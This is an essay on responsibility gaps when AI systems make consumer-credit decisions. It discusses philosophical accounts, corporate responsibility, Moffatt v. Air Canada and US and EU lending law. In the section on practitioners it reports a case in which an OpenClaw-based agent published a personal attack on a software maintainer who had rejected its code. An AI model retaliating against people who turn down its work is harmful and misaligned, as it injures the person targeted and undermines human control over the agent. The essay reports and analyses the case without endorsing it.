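Sparrow argues for a similar gap in warfare by considering everyone who might be responsible. In his example, an aircraft controlled by AI deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The programmers are not responsible if they warned the army that the system might attack the wrong targets. In any case, a system that learns may make choices that they could neither predict nor control. An officer who orders artillery fire is responsible for shells that land off target, but a shell does not choose where to land. If the aircraft really chooses its own targets, Sparrow argues, it would be unfair to hold the officer who sent it responsible for the choice. The aircraft cannot be responsible either, because it cannot suffer punishment, so nobody is responsible for the deaths. Sparrow concludes that armies should not use such weapons, because we owe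 it even to our enemies that someone accept responsibility for killing them.

Sparrow's argument depends on what it means for a machine to choose. It requires an aircraft autonomous enough to excuse the officer but not autonomous enough to be responsible itself, and he admits that the sense in which it could have attacked a different target is "somewhat mysterious". The lender's scoring program has only the aims the lender gave it. It is unpredictable in roughly the way that artillery is, so the manager, like an officer who orders shelling, is responsible for the results.

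Sparrow also doubts that human approval of each decision would solve the problem. A fighter pilot may make the final decision to fire, but if a computer has wrongly labeled another aircraft as hostile, the pilot's decision depends on that label. The clerk who passed on the applicant's score was in a similar position, though with more time and less at stake.

### The wish to see someone punished

In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, Danaher distinguishes a victim's desire for compensation from the desire to see a wrongdoer punished. The law can provide compensation even where nobody is at fault, through strict liability or an insurance fund. But Danaher argues that when robots cause harm, people will look for someone to punish, and neither the robots nor their makers will deserve it. He calls this a retribution gap. By the standard he adopts, deserving punishment requires intention, recklessness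 or gross negligence. The manager who never tested the bureau's records may have been merely careless, in which case the applicant could fairly blame her but not demand her punishment.

Danaher's evidence that people want punishment comes mainly from studies of how people treat one another. In some experiments, participants punished those who broke a group's norms, even at a loss to themselves. Kevin Carlsmith and John Darley found that people base punishment on how serious a wrong is and how blameworthy the wrongdoer is. There are also signs that people take out their anger on machines. After a self-driving car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, people in a city near Phoenix threw rocks at self-driving vans and slashed their tyres.

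This evidence does not settle how people react once they learn that nobody was to blame. If they care about blameworthiness, as Carlsmith and Darley found, some may then stop wanting punishment. A refused car loan is also much less likely than a death to make people want punishment.

### Four kinds of gap

Matthias and Sparrow are mainly concerned with blame. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue that automation can also create gaps in other kinds of responsibility. They describe four gaps and argue that a complicated organisation can have them even if none of its machines learn.

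In a culpability gap, something has gone wrong but everyone involved has a legitimate excuse. Suppose an engineer carefully tested the learning program on last year's applications and the manager relied on her report. Neither could have foreseen how the factory's closure would affect the program. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci fear that if people can regularly avoid blame this way, they will take less care, and victims will be less likely to receive compensation.

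A moral accountability gap arises when people can't explain their own decisions to one another. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's example is a doctor who can't give a patient the reasons for a diagnosis because it came from software the doctor doesn't understand. A loan officer is in the same position if he refuses a customer because the program returned a score of 540 and can only repeat the number. The program's supplier may understand it better but keep its workings secret from competitors. Despite its name, this gap concerns what Shoemaker calls answerability.

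A public accountability gap exists when public bodies fail to explain their decisions to citizens or their representatives. Programmers and data analysts, often at private firms, now have much of the discretion that once belonged to officials who dealt with people individually. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Virginia Eubanks's accounts of contractors who could not or would not explain the failures of software that some US states used to allocate welfare benefits. In consumer credit, the nearest equivalent would be a state student-loan agency whose contractor refused to tell legislators why its program was turning down requests to postpone repayments.

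The active responsibility gap concerns duties to prevent harm. People may not realise they have such a duty, or may lack the skill or will to carry it out. For example, a data scientist at the lender might think her job is to reduce defaults, and never ask how customers will correct mistakes in their records. Her colleague might ask, but not pursue the question because his manager wants the chatbot running by Friday.

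Da Silva objects that calling all four of these "responsibility gaps" invites confusion, because they have different causes and remedies. If the contractor explained its program to the legislators, that would close the public accountability gap, but there might still be nobody to blame. This is a reason to keep the four separate. It also means a lender cannot answer a complaint about one gap by fixing another.

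### Many hands

In 1980 Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands", which arises when so many people contribute to an outcome that it is "difficult even in principle to identify who is morally responsible" (quoted in Da Silva). According to *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026), Helen Nissenbaum's 1996 article on computerised societies treated this as one of four barriers to accountability. The other three are that people blame bugs for harm, that they shift blame onto a convenient target, and that companies claim the benefits of a system while disclaiming responsibility for its harms. The applicant might meet all four in one phone call if the agent tells her that the data came from another company, that there was a glitch, that the clerk should have noticed, and that the terms and conditions exclude liability for errors.

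*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that there is no responsibility gap just because many people contributed to a harm. Its example is the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, which capsized outside the port of Zeebrugge in 1987, killing nearly two hundred people. A crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, somebody else had failed to check them, and the designers had not fitted the ship with lights. The chapter holds that several people were responsible and that the difficulty was finding out who was responsible for what. It compares this to stepping in chewing gum, where the person who dropped it is to blame but is long gone. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) also finds the usual concept of a responsibility gap defective, and proposes replacing it with two more precise concepts, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments".

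Even if we knew exactly who did what, the shares of responsibility might seem too small. Suppose the furniture shop forgot to report the payment, the bureau never asked about it, the manager did not test a sample, and a designer left out any way to upload a receipt. Each made a small mistake, but the woman lost her loan and then, without a car, her job. For Da Silva, a gap is a mismatch of this kind, in which the responsibility we can assign falls short of what the harm seems to call for. But it isn't obvious that blame has to match harm, since someone who forgets to report a payment makes the same mistake whether the customer loses nothing or loses her house.

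### A decision that nobody could have changed

Some researchers study responsibility gaps by describing a decision procedure mathematically. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, call someone "counterfactually responsible" for an outcome if she could have prevented it whatever anyone else did. They apply this definition to clemency for prisoners on death row. In many US states, a prisoner receives clemency only if both a clemency board and the governor support it, and the board decides first.

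The state spares the prisoner only if both the board and the governor support clemency.

| Board (*b*) | Governor (*g*) | Outcome | Who could have guaranteed clemency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Spared | Does not arise |
| 1 | 0 | Executed | The governor |
| 0 | 1 | Executed | Nobody |
| 0 | 0 | Executed | Nobody |

If a prisoner can receive clemency only when both a board and the governor approve it, neither can guarantee it alone. The governor cannot overrule the board's refusal, and the board could not have guaranteed clemency because the governor might have refused. So if the board refuses and the prisoner turns out after his death to have been innocent, nobody is counterfactually responsible for his death.

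A lender could easily set up a procedure like this. Suppose it reverses a refusal only if a complaints officer recommends it and a credit officer then agrees. The complaints officer ignores the applicant's receipt, and later says that the credit officer might have turned her down anyway. This is a poor excuse, because ignoring the receipt guaranteed that the refusal would stand. Jiang and Naumov mention another conception of responsibility, on which a person is responsible for an outcome if his own action guaranteed it. By that test both the board and the complaints officer are responsible. The gap appears only if responsibility requires the power to prevent the outcome single-handedly, which seems too strict. In Jiang and Naumov's definition, this requirement comes from the principle that a person is responsible only if he could have done otherwise, which Harry Frankfurt formulated in 1969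 in order to reject it. *Responsibility gaps and technology* (2025) concludes more generally that the problem of gaps lies in how we think about responsibility, not in advanced technology.

Even on the strict definition, someone may be responsible for the gap itself. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) calls this "second-order" responsibility. If the board had supported clemency, any execution would have been the governor's responsibility, so the board is responsible for the fact that nobody is. Jiang and Naumov prove that if *n* people each act once, in a fixed order and knowing the earlier choices, then somebody is responsible for any bad outcome at some level no higher than *n*. In their example, a paper submitted to a conference is never reviewed. If it had a reviewer, the reviewer is responsible. Otherwise, the committee's chair is responsible for not assigning one.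 Likewise, if nobody at the lender had the job of reading receipts, the person who designed the complaints process is responsible for that.

Suppose three officers at a car lender vote separately on whether an applicant's income, credit history and security are good enough. One officer doubts her income, another her history and the third her security. Each requirement passes by two votes to one, so the lender approves a loan that each officer would have refused. She can't keep up the payments and loses the car, and each officer can point out that he voted against part of the case for lending to her. Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees proved that a procedure of this general kind can avoid both responsibility gaps and "fragmentation" only if it is a dictatorship, in which one person determines the result. Fragmentation means that different people are responsible for different aspects of the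 outcome. Usually nobody in this setting can guarantee the result, so Braham and van Hees ask whether each person took the action most effective in preventing it.

A lender that wanted to avoid gaps could therefore give each loan to a single officer or accept some fragmentation. Fragmentation seems tolerable in consumer credit as long as the bureau and the lender each admit their part, since the bureau already answers for the record and the lender for the refusal. Jiang and Naumov add that the theorem covers only a limited class of procedures. When people act in a fixed order, many procedures without a dictator have no gap, though checking a complicated one for gaps can take an enormous amount of computation.

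### Whether somebody is responsible after all

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that losing control of a machine does not remove responsibility for what it does. In its example, a man with epilepsy decides to drive, has a seizure and seriously injures a cyclist. He couldn't control the car during the seizure, but he is responsible because he knew the risk and chose to take it. In the same way, the chapter argues, an army that deploys autonomous weapons knows roughly what can go wrong, even if it can't predict when. According to Da Silva's summary, Königs calls responsibility gaps a "philosophical mirage" on similar grounds, attributing the harms to recklessness or malice on the part of developers or users.

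This is a good reply to Matthias when the lender was careless, but it works less well when the lender was careful. Knowingly taking a risk makes someone blameworthy only if the risk was unreasonable. If the driver had gone ten years without a seizure and his doctor had told him it was safe to drive, few people would blame him for the accident. Similarly, a lender that tested its program thoroughly, checked it every month and corrected mistakes quickly might still refuse a good applicant, and it is hard to see whom she should blame.

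Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller accept that automation may leave some harms that nobody is responsible for. Bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions, and we do not think morality has failed because nobody is to blame. They hold that we may use a technology if it reduces the overall risk, keeps the risk to each person as low as possible, and fails no more often than is technically unavoidable. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that engineers know what counts as reasonable care in building a bridge, whereas people disagree about what counts as reasonable care with AI systems. The disagreement should be narrower for lending than for weapons or cars, because a lender can compare its program's refusals with those of its loan officers and with what borrowers later repaid. But a lender rarely learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, so it could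 repeat the same mistake for years.

According to Da Silva, Himmelreich counts a case as a responsibility gap only if something with at least minimal agency did the act, nobody is responsible for it, and a human who had done it would have been responsible. The original refusal fails the last condition. A loan officer who relied in good faith on the bureau's false record would have made an innocent mistake, so replacing her with software did not remove anyone who would have been to blame. The refusal in April may meet all three conditions, because an officer who turned people down for having once bought a sofa on credit would be open to blame for using such a foolish rule.

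Himmelreich also thinks that we can usually find a person with enough control if we describe the case properly. The manager had full control over the decision to deploy a program that could adopt new rules without anyone looking at them, even though she did not decide to refuse this particular woman. Described this way, she is responsible for a policy that resulted in the refusal. That will satisfy an applicant who wants to know whose decision led to her refusal, but it may not satisfy one who wants to hold somebody responsible for wronging her in particular.

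Tigard, again in Da Silva's account, suggests that other practices, such as giving reasons when nobody deserves blame, can deal with some apparent gaps in accountability. This would help the applicant a good deal. The lender's new head of complaints did nothing wrong, but she can find out that the program had begun to penalise furniture credit, say so, and have the rule removed. Da Silva points out that an explanation doesn't satisfy a demand for redress. But redress is often available without blame, and if the lender was careful, the applicant may have no good claim to anything more.

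### Taking responsibility afterwards

Kiener proposes a different remedy, drawing on David Enoch's work. Someone who was not responsible for a harm can take responsibility for it afterwards and accept the consequences a fully responsible person would have faced. Suppose the head of complaints writes to the applicant: "I have taken this over. I will find out what happened, and we'll pay for the car you had to rent." Her promise gives the applicant grounds to complain about her if she does neither.

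It is less clear that someone who takes responsibility for a harm can also take on the blame. Enoch himself thinks that nobody can choose to be blameworthy. Kiener makes a related objection to the idea that chief executives fill responsibility gaps just because of their role. If the chief executive was blameworthy, there was never a gap, and if she was not, she cannot accept blame for the harm. Da Silva also doubts that a new chief executive can genuinely apologise for something she had no part in. So a person who takes responsibility can give answers and make amends, but probably does not become culpable. Taking responsibility also depends on someone being willing, and few staff may be willing at a lender that rewards them for closing complaints quickly.

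### What people who work with AI report

Nguyen and colleagues studied the question by re-analysing interviews with 27 AI professionals, which they had conducted for a wider project. Thirteen interviewees had technical jobs, seven were legal specialists and seven worked on the social side of the technology. They averaged six years' experience. The researchers sorted 248 passages from the interviews into themes and compared them with 15 academic papers.

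The most common theme, with 38 passages, was that the relevant law is unclear, contested or different from place to place. Another 24 passages concerned responsibility spread across several companies, and 23 concerned responsibility spread within one. An engineer contrasted AI with traditional software, where a fault might be in line 300 of a particular file. Another compared AI developers to an aircraft maker that blames its suppliers, and imagined one saying, "I am just using someone else's component". In 20 passages, practitioners were unaware of accountability standards or did not apply them, a theme that none of the academic papers had raised. These figures show how much material supports each theme, not how common the problems are.

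Nguyen and colleagues argue that some arrangements of people, systems and institutions make accountability unachievable "regardless of effort" unless the arrangement changes. Their main example is an agent built with OpenClaw, a free program that lets a language model act on a user's behalf. After a volunteer maintainer of a software library rejected the agent's code, it wrote and published a personal attack on him, and for more than a week nobody could identify the person who ran the agent. The researchers found 17 of their 20 conditions for unaccountability in this case.

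A bank is much easier to find. Nguyen and colleagues also accept that clear roles can solve the diffusion of responsibility within a company, and that new rules or different incentives could solve most of the other problems. They consider a solution impossible in principle only when people try to hold the AI system itself to account. They name credit scoring as an area where others should test their framework. For now, the interviews are better evidence that practitioners struggle to tell who is responsible than that nobody is.

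### Gaps that might be welcome

Some philosophers think that we should leave certain responsibility gaps open. According to Da Silva, Danaher argued in 2022 that machines could relieve people of tragic choices, in which even the right decision does serious harm. For example, a lender's hardship fund might have only enough money left to save one of two families from losing their home. Whoever chooses between them may feel guilty for years, while a machine would feel nothing. Danaher thinks it can be better to delegate such a choice, even if nobody is then responsible for it. But he also thinks that people should sometimes bear the burden of making hard choices themselves.

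Few consumer decisions are tragic in this way. Approving the applicant's loan would not have taken anything from another family, so automation did not spare the staff a terrible choice. Even in the hardship case, automation mainly benefits the person who would have had to choose. The family that loses its home still has reason to ask why, and whoever set the fund's priorities can be asked to defend them.

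*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues more generally that a responsibility gap need not be a disaster. One purpose of holding people responsible is to prevent further harm, but a programmer can often do that by repairing the system, even when there is nobody to punish. Another purpose is to affirm that the victim matters, which the chapter suggests is also possible without blame, as when a funeral honours a dead soldier. A lender could do something similar for the applicant by admitting the mistake, correcting it and telling her what it had changed. But repairs depend on someone finding the fault, and staff who know that nobody will hold them responsible have less reason to look for it.

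### The gaps that remain in consumer lending

Culpability gaps are probably rarer in lending than Matthias's argument implies. If the lender ignored a risk it knew about or should have known about, somebody there is to blame. If it took every reasonable precaution, the applicant has had bad luck, and she can ask for a correction without showing that anyone wronged her. The hardest cases are those in which many people made small mistakes. Even then, the difficulty is usually finding out who did what, which the lender can do much more easily than she can.

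The moral accountability gap remains more often. It arises whenever a lender relies on a program that its own staff cannot explain, however careful they have been. The lender can sometimes close the gap by using a simpler program or insisting that the supplier disclose how the program works. If it does neither, the officer will still have no explanation to give beyond the score of 540.

The public accountability gap applies directly only where a public body makes the loan or the decision, so many consumers will never encounter it. But a private lender whose supplier withholds information may be just as unable to answer a regulator's questions.

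The active responsibility gap seems the most serious of the four, because it exists before anyone has been refused and can lead to the others. It is also fairly easy to close. If in January the lender assigns someone to check every new rule the program adopts, by April she has either caught the one about furniture or owes an explanation for missing it.

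## Why the institution answers for its systems

The applicant's complaint goes to the lender, which is a company. Philosophers disagree about whether a company can literally be responsible for anything, or whether "the lender" is only shorthand for the people who work there. The answer matters most when each of those people has an excuse.

### How a company makes a decision

Peter French argued in *The Corporation as a Moral Person* (1979) that companies act on reasons of their own. Each has what he called a corporate internal decision structure, made up of a chart of posts and a set of rules for recognising which decisions count as the company's. When the manager signs the contract with the credit bureau, her decision counts as the lender's because its rules give her post the power to buy data. A purchase outside that power would be hers alone. Her reasons can also differ from the lender's.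 She may have picked this bureau because a friend works there, while the lender's recorded reason is that the bureau's scores were cheap.

French was thinking of human executives, but his account extends easily to software. If a lender's policy is to refuse every applicant who scores below 560, each refusal the program issues is the lender's decision, whether or not the program has a mind.

Acting on reasons isn't enough for responsibility, since small children do it. Pettit's *Responsibility Incorporated* (2007) adds three conditions. The group must face a morally significant choice, be able to judge the options on good evidence, and control which one it takes. Pettit and List restated these conditions in *Group Agency* (2011), and List later adapted them for machines. A lender that closed its complaints office would be less able to judge its options, but that would be a poor excuse, because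 it chose to know less.

The condition about control is puzzling, because everything a company does is done by somebody who could have refused. Pettit compares this to water boiling in a closed flask until the glass cracks. One molecule happens to hit the weak spot, but the heat makes it almost certain that some molecule will. Similarly, a lender that pays staff for each complaint they close controls whether some clerk is likely to ignore the receipt, even though each clerk controls whether he does so himself.

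### A verdict that no member shares

List and Pettit deny that a company's judgements are no more than the sum of its members' judgements, because of what Pettit calls the discursive dilemma. The three officers at the car lender faced this dilemma when they approved a loan that each would have refused. It is harder to avoid when a group must also give its reasons. Suppose a lender's credit committee of three officers is reviewing a customer. The committee must cancel her credit line if her income has fallen, she has missed payments elsewhere, and a lower limit would not be enough protection. Otherwise it must leave the line open.

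| Officer | Income has fallen | Missed payments elsewhere | Lower limit not enough | Cancel? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amir | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Beth | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Carl | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

If the committee votes on each condition and then applies its rule, it cancels the line, although all three officers would have kept it open. If it votes directly on cancelling, the line stays open, although a majority accepts each of the conditions that together require cancelling it. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no procedure can guarantee complete and consistent group judgements on connected questions like these if it allows members any consistent set of views, gives them equal weight and settles every question by the same method.

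Suppose the committee follows its rule and cancels the customer's credit line. If she asks why, Amir cannot sincerely defend the decision, because he thinks a lower limit would have been enough. Beth and Carl cannot defend it either. The committee, however, can cite its three findings. If the customer sends payslips proving that her income never fell, the committee has to drop that finding and restore the line. It can therefore give reasons for its decision and revise it if those reasons fail, which is most of what answerability requires.

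### Whether only people can be responsible

Manuel Velasquez rejected corporate moral responsibility in *Why Corporations Are Not Morally Responsible for Anything They Do* (1983). In his view, a person is responsible for an act only if she brought it about through her own intentions and bodily movements. A company has no body, so every act we attribute to it originates in people. Velasquez also worried that blaming a company could harm the wrong people. A fine on a lender, for example, may fall on shareholders and junior staff who did nothing wrong, while the employees who did wrong keep their jobs.

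An individualist like Velasquez can also explain the credit committee. The officers knew the rule, saw the result and could have stopped, so each is responsible for letting through a cancellation they thought was wrong. This explanation works well for three people in a room, but less well if one department checks income, another checks missed payments and a program combines their findings, because then nobody sees the whole case. Whoever designed the process may be to blame, unless they had good reason to think it would work.

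Pettit replies that if we blame only individuals, we may find too little blame to assign, and companies will have an incentive to organise work so that everyone has an excuse. His example is the Herald of Free Enterprise. The official inquiry found sloppiness throughout the ferry company, yet the courts convicted nobody. This is a good reason to want companies to be responsible, but, as with List's hurricane, it doesn't prove that they are.

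The case for holding companies responsible therefore rests on the three conditions, and it is stronger for answerability than for blame. The committee can have reasons that none of its members has, so the customer can demand an answer from it. But the committee cannot feel guilty, and if blame requires an agent that can feel, as Véliz's account implies, Velasquez is right about blame.

### Reasons that need no corporate mind

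The lender chose the software, profits from it, can correct it, and can pay compensation. These facts count in favour of making the lender answer for the software's decisions, even if companies cannot be blamed.

The lender is responsible mainly because it chose to use the program and decided how carefully to check it. The applicant had no say in those decisions and could not have inspected the program. The staff involved may have left by the time she complains, but the lender is still there to answer her.

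Profit is less straightforward, because customers may benefit too. In Consumer Finance Monitor's *Agentic AI in Consumer Financial Services*, a podcast from the law firm Ballard Spahr, the lawyer Joseph Schuster argues that AI lets lenders offer credit to people they once had to turn away. Delicia Hand of Consumer Reports, a consumer organisation, accepts that AI can lower costs and improve fraud detection, but doubts that consumer demand is driving its adoption. In a survey she describes in Consumer Finance Monitor's *AI in Financial Services*, faster decisions were the benefit people most associated with AI, but only 18 per cent called speed a priority. A woman refused by mistake gains nothing, so it seems fair that those who do gain should cover her loss. The lender can arrange this by compensating her and spreading the cost across its prices.

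An institution's power to correct an error supports a duty to do so, even if the institution was not at fault. A credit bureau can amend an applicant's file, but only the lender can reopen her application. The lender's ability to pay is a weak reason by itself to hold it responsible, since a rich stranger could pay too. It matters because the lender is already connected to the applicant's loss in other ways.

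These arguments justify asking the lender for reasons, a correction and compensation, but not resenting it. If the lender was careful, it may owe her the cost of the rented car without deserving blame.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Air Canada once seemed to argue that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The dispute was *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claim decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that people who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply also linked to a page where the airline ruled out applications after travel.

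Moffatt also phoned the airline, and an employee said the reduced fare would be about 380 Canadian dollars each way. Nothing in the evidence suggests that they discussed applying for it afterwards. Moffatt bought a ticket from Vancouver to Toronto for $794.98 and a return ticket for $845.38, then applied for the reduction on 17 November. After months of emails, an employee admitted in February 2023 that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but pointed out the link, and the airline still refused the refund. The airline says it offered a $200 coupon, which Moffatt did not accept.

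The airline argued before the tribunal that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took the argument to imply that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". He called this "a remarkable submission" and replied that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website, and that the airline was responsible for all of it. He saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. The airline also relied on its contract terms, but never produced them.

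Rivers found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. It owed Moffatt a duty of care, it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and Moffatt had reasonably relied on the reply and lost money. Rivers awarded $812.02, made up of $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees. He put the combined price of the two tickets at $1,630.36, which seems to be a mistake, because their prices add up to ten dollars more.

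The law professor Oren Bar-Gill said on the Ballard Spahr podcast that he thinks the tribunal was exactly right. He draws a general rule from the case, that a principal is responsible for its agents, and expects it to cover AI agents. Rivers reasoned more narrowly. He treated the chatbot as a web page and found the airline careless, so a company that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might argue that it had taken reasonable care. That defence would be much harder under Bar-Gill's rule, because a principal can be liable for an agent's conduct even if it chose and supervised the agent well.

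The decision carries little weight as precedent. Business Law Today points out that it does not come from a court, and Steve Hedley called the analysis rather superficial in an email thread among lawyers that Daly also joined (Daly, 2024, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*). The decision would not help the loan applicant much anyway, because her chatbot closed her complaint but told her nothing false that she relied on.

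### The duty to give reasons

American law gives her a more useful right, which is to learn the specific reasons for a refusal. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act is a federal law against discrimination in lending, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, applies it through Regulation B. The CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications* normally gives a lender 30 days after receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. A lender that refuses her must either state its specific reasons or tell her that she has 60 days to ask for them, and give the name, address and phone number of a person or office that will supply them. Telling her that she missed the qualifying score is not enough, so the chatbot's display of a score and a cut-off would not meet the requirement. The lender has to tell her about the unpaid debt in her file, which is how she learns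 that her receipt matters.

The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, says that a lender's reasons for denying credit must accurately describe the factors it actually scored. One accepted way to find those reasons is to compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who only just passed. If an applicant got 20 points for payment history against their average of 45, and 10 for length of residence against their 12, payment history comes first because its shortfall is 25 points rather than 2.

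Under this rule, if the learning program's new penalty for furniture credit was a principal reason for the refusal in April, the lender had to disclose it, however odd it looked. But a lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against someone, and may simply write "length of residence". Because the lender does not have to defend its reasons, the duty covers only part of answerability.

A lender must give the reasons for its decision even if its model is too complex for it to identify them, according to the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022). Greenberg Traurig's *Complex lending algorithms cannot excuse failure to provide specific principal reasons* (2022) reports the agency's position that a lender cannot justify non-compliance on the ground that its technology is "too complicated or opaque to understand".

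The following year, the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023–03* (2023) addressed the checklists in the agency's sample notices, which include reasons such as "insufficient bank references". According to ICBA's *CFPB issues guidance on credit denials by lenders using AI* (2023), a summary from a bankers' association, lenders could not tick a box that did not reflect the actual reason. Industry lawyers objected in Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB calls for increased specificity and accuracy on reasons for credit denials* (2023) that the CFPB now wanted far more detail than its own forms contained, and that the guidance had nothing to do with AI. They had a point about AI, since the same duty applies to a loan officer who decides without software.

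The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. The withdrawal removed the agency's interpretation and may make enforcement less likely, but it left Regulation B in place. Regulation B requires lenders to give the actual reasons for refusing credit and makes no exception for models that nobody understands, so a lender that cannot find out why it refused someone still cannot comply.

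The CFPB then amended Regulation B in April 2026, with effect from 21 July, according to GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026). The CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* describes three changes. The agency now says the Act does not cover disparate impact, meaning neutral practices that fall more heavily on a protected group. It also narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants and restricted special credit programs for disadvantaged groups. *CFPB guts core Equal Credit Opportunity Act protections*, from the consumer law organisation NCLC, lists the same three changes. None of them removes the duty to give reasons. An applicant can still learn that furniture credit counted against her, but if that rule hit one ethnic group hardest, the CFPB would no longer treat the effect alone as a breach.

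In November 2026 the campaign group Better Markets complained that AI guidance from the OCC, which supervises national banks, ignored the risk of unfair refusals without clear reasons (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants*, 2026). A borrower refused over her rental history also has different rights depending on how the lender got the record (PYMNTS, *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny*, 2026). Colorado will go further from 1 January 2027, when banks there will have to show customers all the data AI used to refuse them and give them a way to correct it (Crosman, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*, 2026). An applicant with a receipt that disproves the bank's data would then have somewhere to send it.

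### When the lender bought the model

Many lenders did not build the software they use. If the supplier of a scoring program keeps its workings secret, the lender may say that only the supplier can explain a loan refusal.

In the US, a lender that relies on another company's model or decision must still give the consumer reasons, because Regulation B puts that duty on the creditor. FedFin's *AI Adverse-Action Requirements*, an analysis of the 2022 circular, reached the same conclusion. The circular is no longer in effect, but the creditor still has the duty. The official commentary contains a narrow exception for notices. If another company sends the notice on the lender's behalf and gets it wrong, the lender is not liable as long as it supplied accurate information on time and had reasonable procedures. The exception would not cover a lender that never knew the reasons, because it could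 not have supplied them.

A lender can sign a contract that requires the system's supplier to reimburse the lender for whatever it has to pay customers. The contract determines which company bears the cost in the end, but it doesn't bind the applicant, who never signed it. If the supplier goes bankrupt, the lender still owes the applicant.

Answering for a decision is different from being to blame for it. A small credit union may be unable to make a large supplier reveal how its program works, and a supplier that hid a known fault is more to blame than the customer it deceived. Suppliers may also have legal duties, as the EU's Court of Justice held of the German credit bureau SCHUFA in 2023. But the credit union still bears some of the blame, because it could have asked for the list of scored factors before buying and refused to buy without it.

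American bank regulators have also revised their guidance on managing the risks of models. In *CFPB Finalizes Rule to Scale Back ECOA Protections*, Burlingham describes the new approach as more flexible. A bank that has more freedom to decide how to test a program is less able to blame the supplier for tests it chose to skip.

### Suing the software's maker in the EU

An applicant in the EU might hope to claim against the software's maker. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault, and it counts software as a product. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. A company that develops software for its own use is also a manufacturer, so a lender that wrote its own scoring program could count as one.

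The directive would also help claimants when a system is opaque. A claimant with a plausible case can have the court order the defendant to disclose evidence. If technical complexity still makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, but the claimant shows that one is likely, the court must presume the defect exists unless the defendant rebuts that presumption.

The European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) does not help someone who has only lost a loan. It covers death or personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, as well as damage to property and the destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. Its recitals state that pure economic loss, privacy infringements and discrimination do not by themselves trigger liability. If a faulty banking app wiped a loan applicant's family photographs, she might recover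 the cost of restoring them, but she could not recover the cost of a car she rented because a program wrongly refused her loan.

Under the directive, financial losses such as lost wages count only when they result from one of the listed kinds of damage, such as injury. An applicant who became clinically depressed after a refusal might try to use this route, but she would have to show that her illness resulted from the scoring software lacking the safety people are entitled to expect. Her better options are claims under contract, data protection or national liability law, which the directive leaves intact.

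### Penalties as a business cost

A lender that is liable for its mistakes may still find it cheaper to keep making them. Suppose it wrongly refuses 1,000 applicants a year and each loses $800, but only 20 pursue a claim and win. It pays $16,000 for mistakes that cost the applicants $800,000. If hiring people to read receipts would cost $300,000, the lender saves money by not hiring them.

In principle, a larger penalty solves this. If each mistake does harm *h* and the lender pays for only a fraction *p* of its mistakes, it must pay *h/p* each time to bear their full cost. Here that is $800 divided by 0.02, or $40,000. An award like Moffatt's, which covers only the claimant's own loss with interest and fees, is far smaller. A regulator could make up the difference with a fine, but it would first have to find out about the other 980 people. Hand observes that when these systems fail, consumers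 can be left with almost all the burden of correcting the errors, and many will give up.

Even a penalty of the right size would not make anyone at the lender explain the decision, because the directors could budget for it every year as another expense. The duty to give reasons doesn't guarantee an explanation from a person either, because software can fill in the notice. The applicant could receive accurate reasons and a cheque without any employee having thought about her case.

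Moffatt won after fifteen months, a year after an airline employee admitted the chatbot's mistake. Rivers's decision does not identify that employee or whoever at the airline decided to keep contesting the claim.

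## Why particular people in the institution should answer too

The tribunal could order Air Canada to pay Moffatt without finding out who at the airline had decided to fight the claim. That may be enough for a dispute over a few hundred dollars. But if only the company ever has to answer for its mistakes, it can treat them as a running cost, and none of its staff have to explain them. The UK has tried to prevent this in finance by making senior managers personally answerable for parts of the business, including those run by software.

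### From the company to a person

Pettit and Velasquez disagree about corporate responsibility, but both accept that companies act only through people. The cut-off is the lender's policy, but people proposed and approved it. That alone doesn't make them blameworthy. Although none of the three officers on the credit committee could sincerely defend cancelling the customer's credit line, somebody chose the voting procedure, and the customer could ask that person to explain the choice.

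A fine on a company may not affect the employees who did wrong, as Velasquez feared, and customers may end up paying it through higher charges. Fining a manager penalises her directly, and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat their customers, forbids firms to pay the fines it imposes on their staff.

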